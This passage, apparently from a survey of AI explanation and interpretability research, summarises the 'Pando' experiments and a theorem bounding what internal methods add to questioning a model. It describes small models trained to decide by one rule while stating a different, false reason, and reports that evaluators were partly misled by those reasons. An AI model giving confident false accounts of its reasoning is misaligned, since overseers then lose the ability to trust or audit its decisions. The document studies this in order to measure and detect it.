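A model's explanation of its decision is hard to grade because usually nobody knows the full reason for the decision. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, solved this by choosing the reasons themselves. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions about whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violates a policy. Each case had ten fields, such as a car's brand, colour and price, and each copy learned a randomly chosen decision tree that used one to four of those fields.

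A third of the models learned only to make decisions. Another third also learned to give the true reason after each decision. The rest learned to give a reason from a different rule, which shared no fields with the true one. Such a model might reject a car because of its price but confidently give its colour as the reason.

Zhong and colleagues showed an AI evaluator ten of a model's decisions and had it write down the rule it thought the model was following. A second AI then applied that rule to 90 new cases. In some tests the evaluator also saw the model's explanations, which the researchers obtained by starting the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because". In others it saw the output of one method that reads the model's internals.

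Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much an internal method can add to questioning the model. Let D be the decisions the evaluator has seen, V the model's explanation, W the output of the internal method, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the evidence in brackets, which also sees the new case. The theorem states that

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

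The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already knows D, V and X. If the explanation states the whole rule and the reader knows it is true, no uncertainty remains and W can't improve the predictions.

The proof uses the best predictor, which always picks the more likely decision. If "yes" has probability η, this predictor is right with probability ½ + |η − ½|. W can raise that accuracy by at most the amount it shifts η, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the average shift. Suppose a reader gives "yes" a 50% chance, and W changes this to 60% half of the time and to 40% the other half. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The mutual information is about 0.020, so the theorem's upper limit on the gain is √0.010, or just over ten percentage points.

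The theorem is only about predicting decisions. If an evaluator already knew every decision two models would make, W could not improve the evaluator's predictions, even if it showed that the models used different mechanisms.

It also assumes an ideal reader, who knows how far to trust an explanation and can benefit even from a false one. In *Pando*, the false reasons never mention a field from the true rule, so a reader who knew this could rule those fields out. Real evaluators may just believe them. These are the average accuracies on new cases:

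| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanations taught | True explanations taught | False explanations taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
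| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it had learned to tell the truth, raising accuracy by 8.8 points. Accuracy might have been higher if Zhong and colleagues had not cut the explanations off after ten tokens, which may be too few for a rule with several fields. With false explanations, accuracy fell by 1.9 points. That drop is within the margin of error, but the evaluator also cited the false fields more often than chance, so the explanations probably misled it.

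Relevance patching, which uses a modified gradient calculation, was the most useful internal method. It added 4.7 points when the models had learned no explanations, 6.4 when they had learned true ones and 3.7 when they had learned false ones. The plain gradient added 2.6 to 2.9 points. The other three methods gave no reliable benefit: the logit lens, which translates the activations at each layer into words; sparse autoencoders, which split the activations into labelled features; and circuit tracing, which follows the influence of such features through the network.

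Zhong and colleagues investigated why the methods differed. Relevance patching gave scores that depended mostly on whether a field was part of the rule, while the logit lens scores depended mostly on which field it was, whether or not the model used it. Even relevance patching helped little with the hardest rules. When a rule used four fields and the model had learned no explanations, the evaluator's accuracy was between 57% and 61% with every method.

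Knowing what kind of rule to look for was almost as useful as access to the network. A simple program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten decisions scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, compared with 78.7% for relevance patching. The program used nothing from inside the model, but it relied on the rule being a decision tree, which an auditor of an ordinary model would not know.

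The models were small and their rules artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to larger systems. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to decide by one rule and give another in its explanations. Suppose one model rejects cars because of their colour and another because of their price, but both models' explanations cite colour. If the two have made the same decision on every car so far, a user can't tell from their decisions and explanations which model's explanation is correct.

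### Does privileged access provide a guarantee?

A model might still have information about itself that nobody else could learn from its behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) calls this privileged access, a term philosophers use for the special way people know their own mental states. For example, you can feel that you are hungry, while other people have to infer it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the evidence that language models have such access is mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Models can estimate their temperature, a setting that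 controls how random their word choices are, but another model that reads the same text can estimate it equally well.

Even a language model with real privileged access to the reasons for its decisions could give a false explanation, because training can reward a false explanation as much as a true one. A belief map agrees with an agent's action values because every update changes both in the same way, but nothing in ordinary training links a language model's explanation to its decision like this.

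There is still no guarantee that when the computation behind a model's decision changes, its explanation will change to match. Training on interventions helps, but only for the internal states that researchers know how to change. Good results on those states are evidence, but not proof, that explanations would also match changes in other states.

Even a perfect link of this kind could not recover information that training has erased. Two language models with identical weights but different training histories would answer questions about their pasts in the same way, as would the two learners with identical tables.
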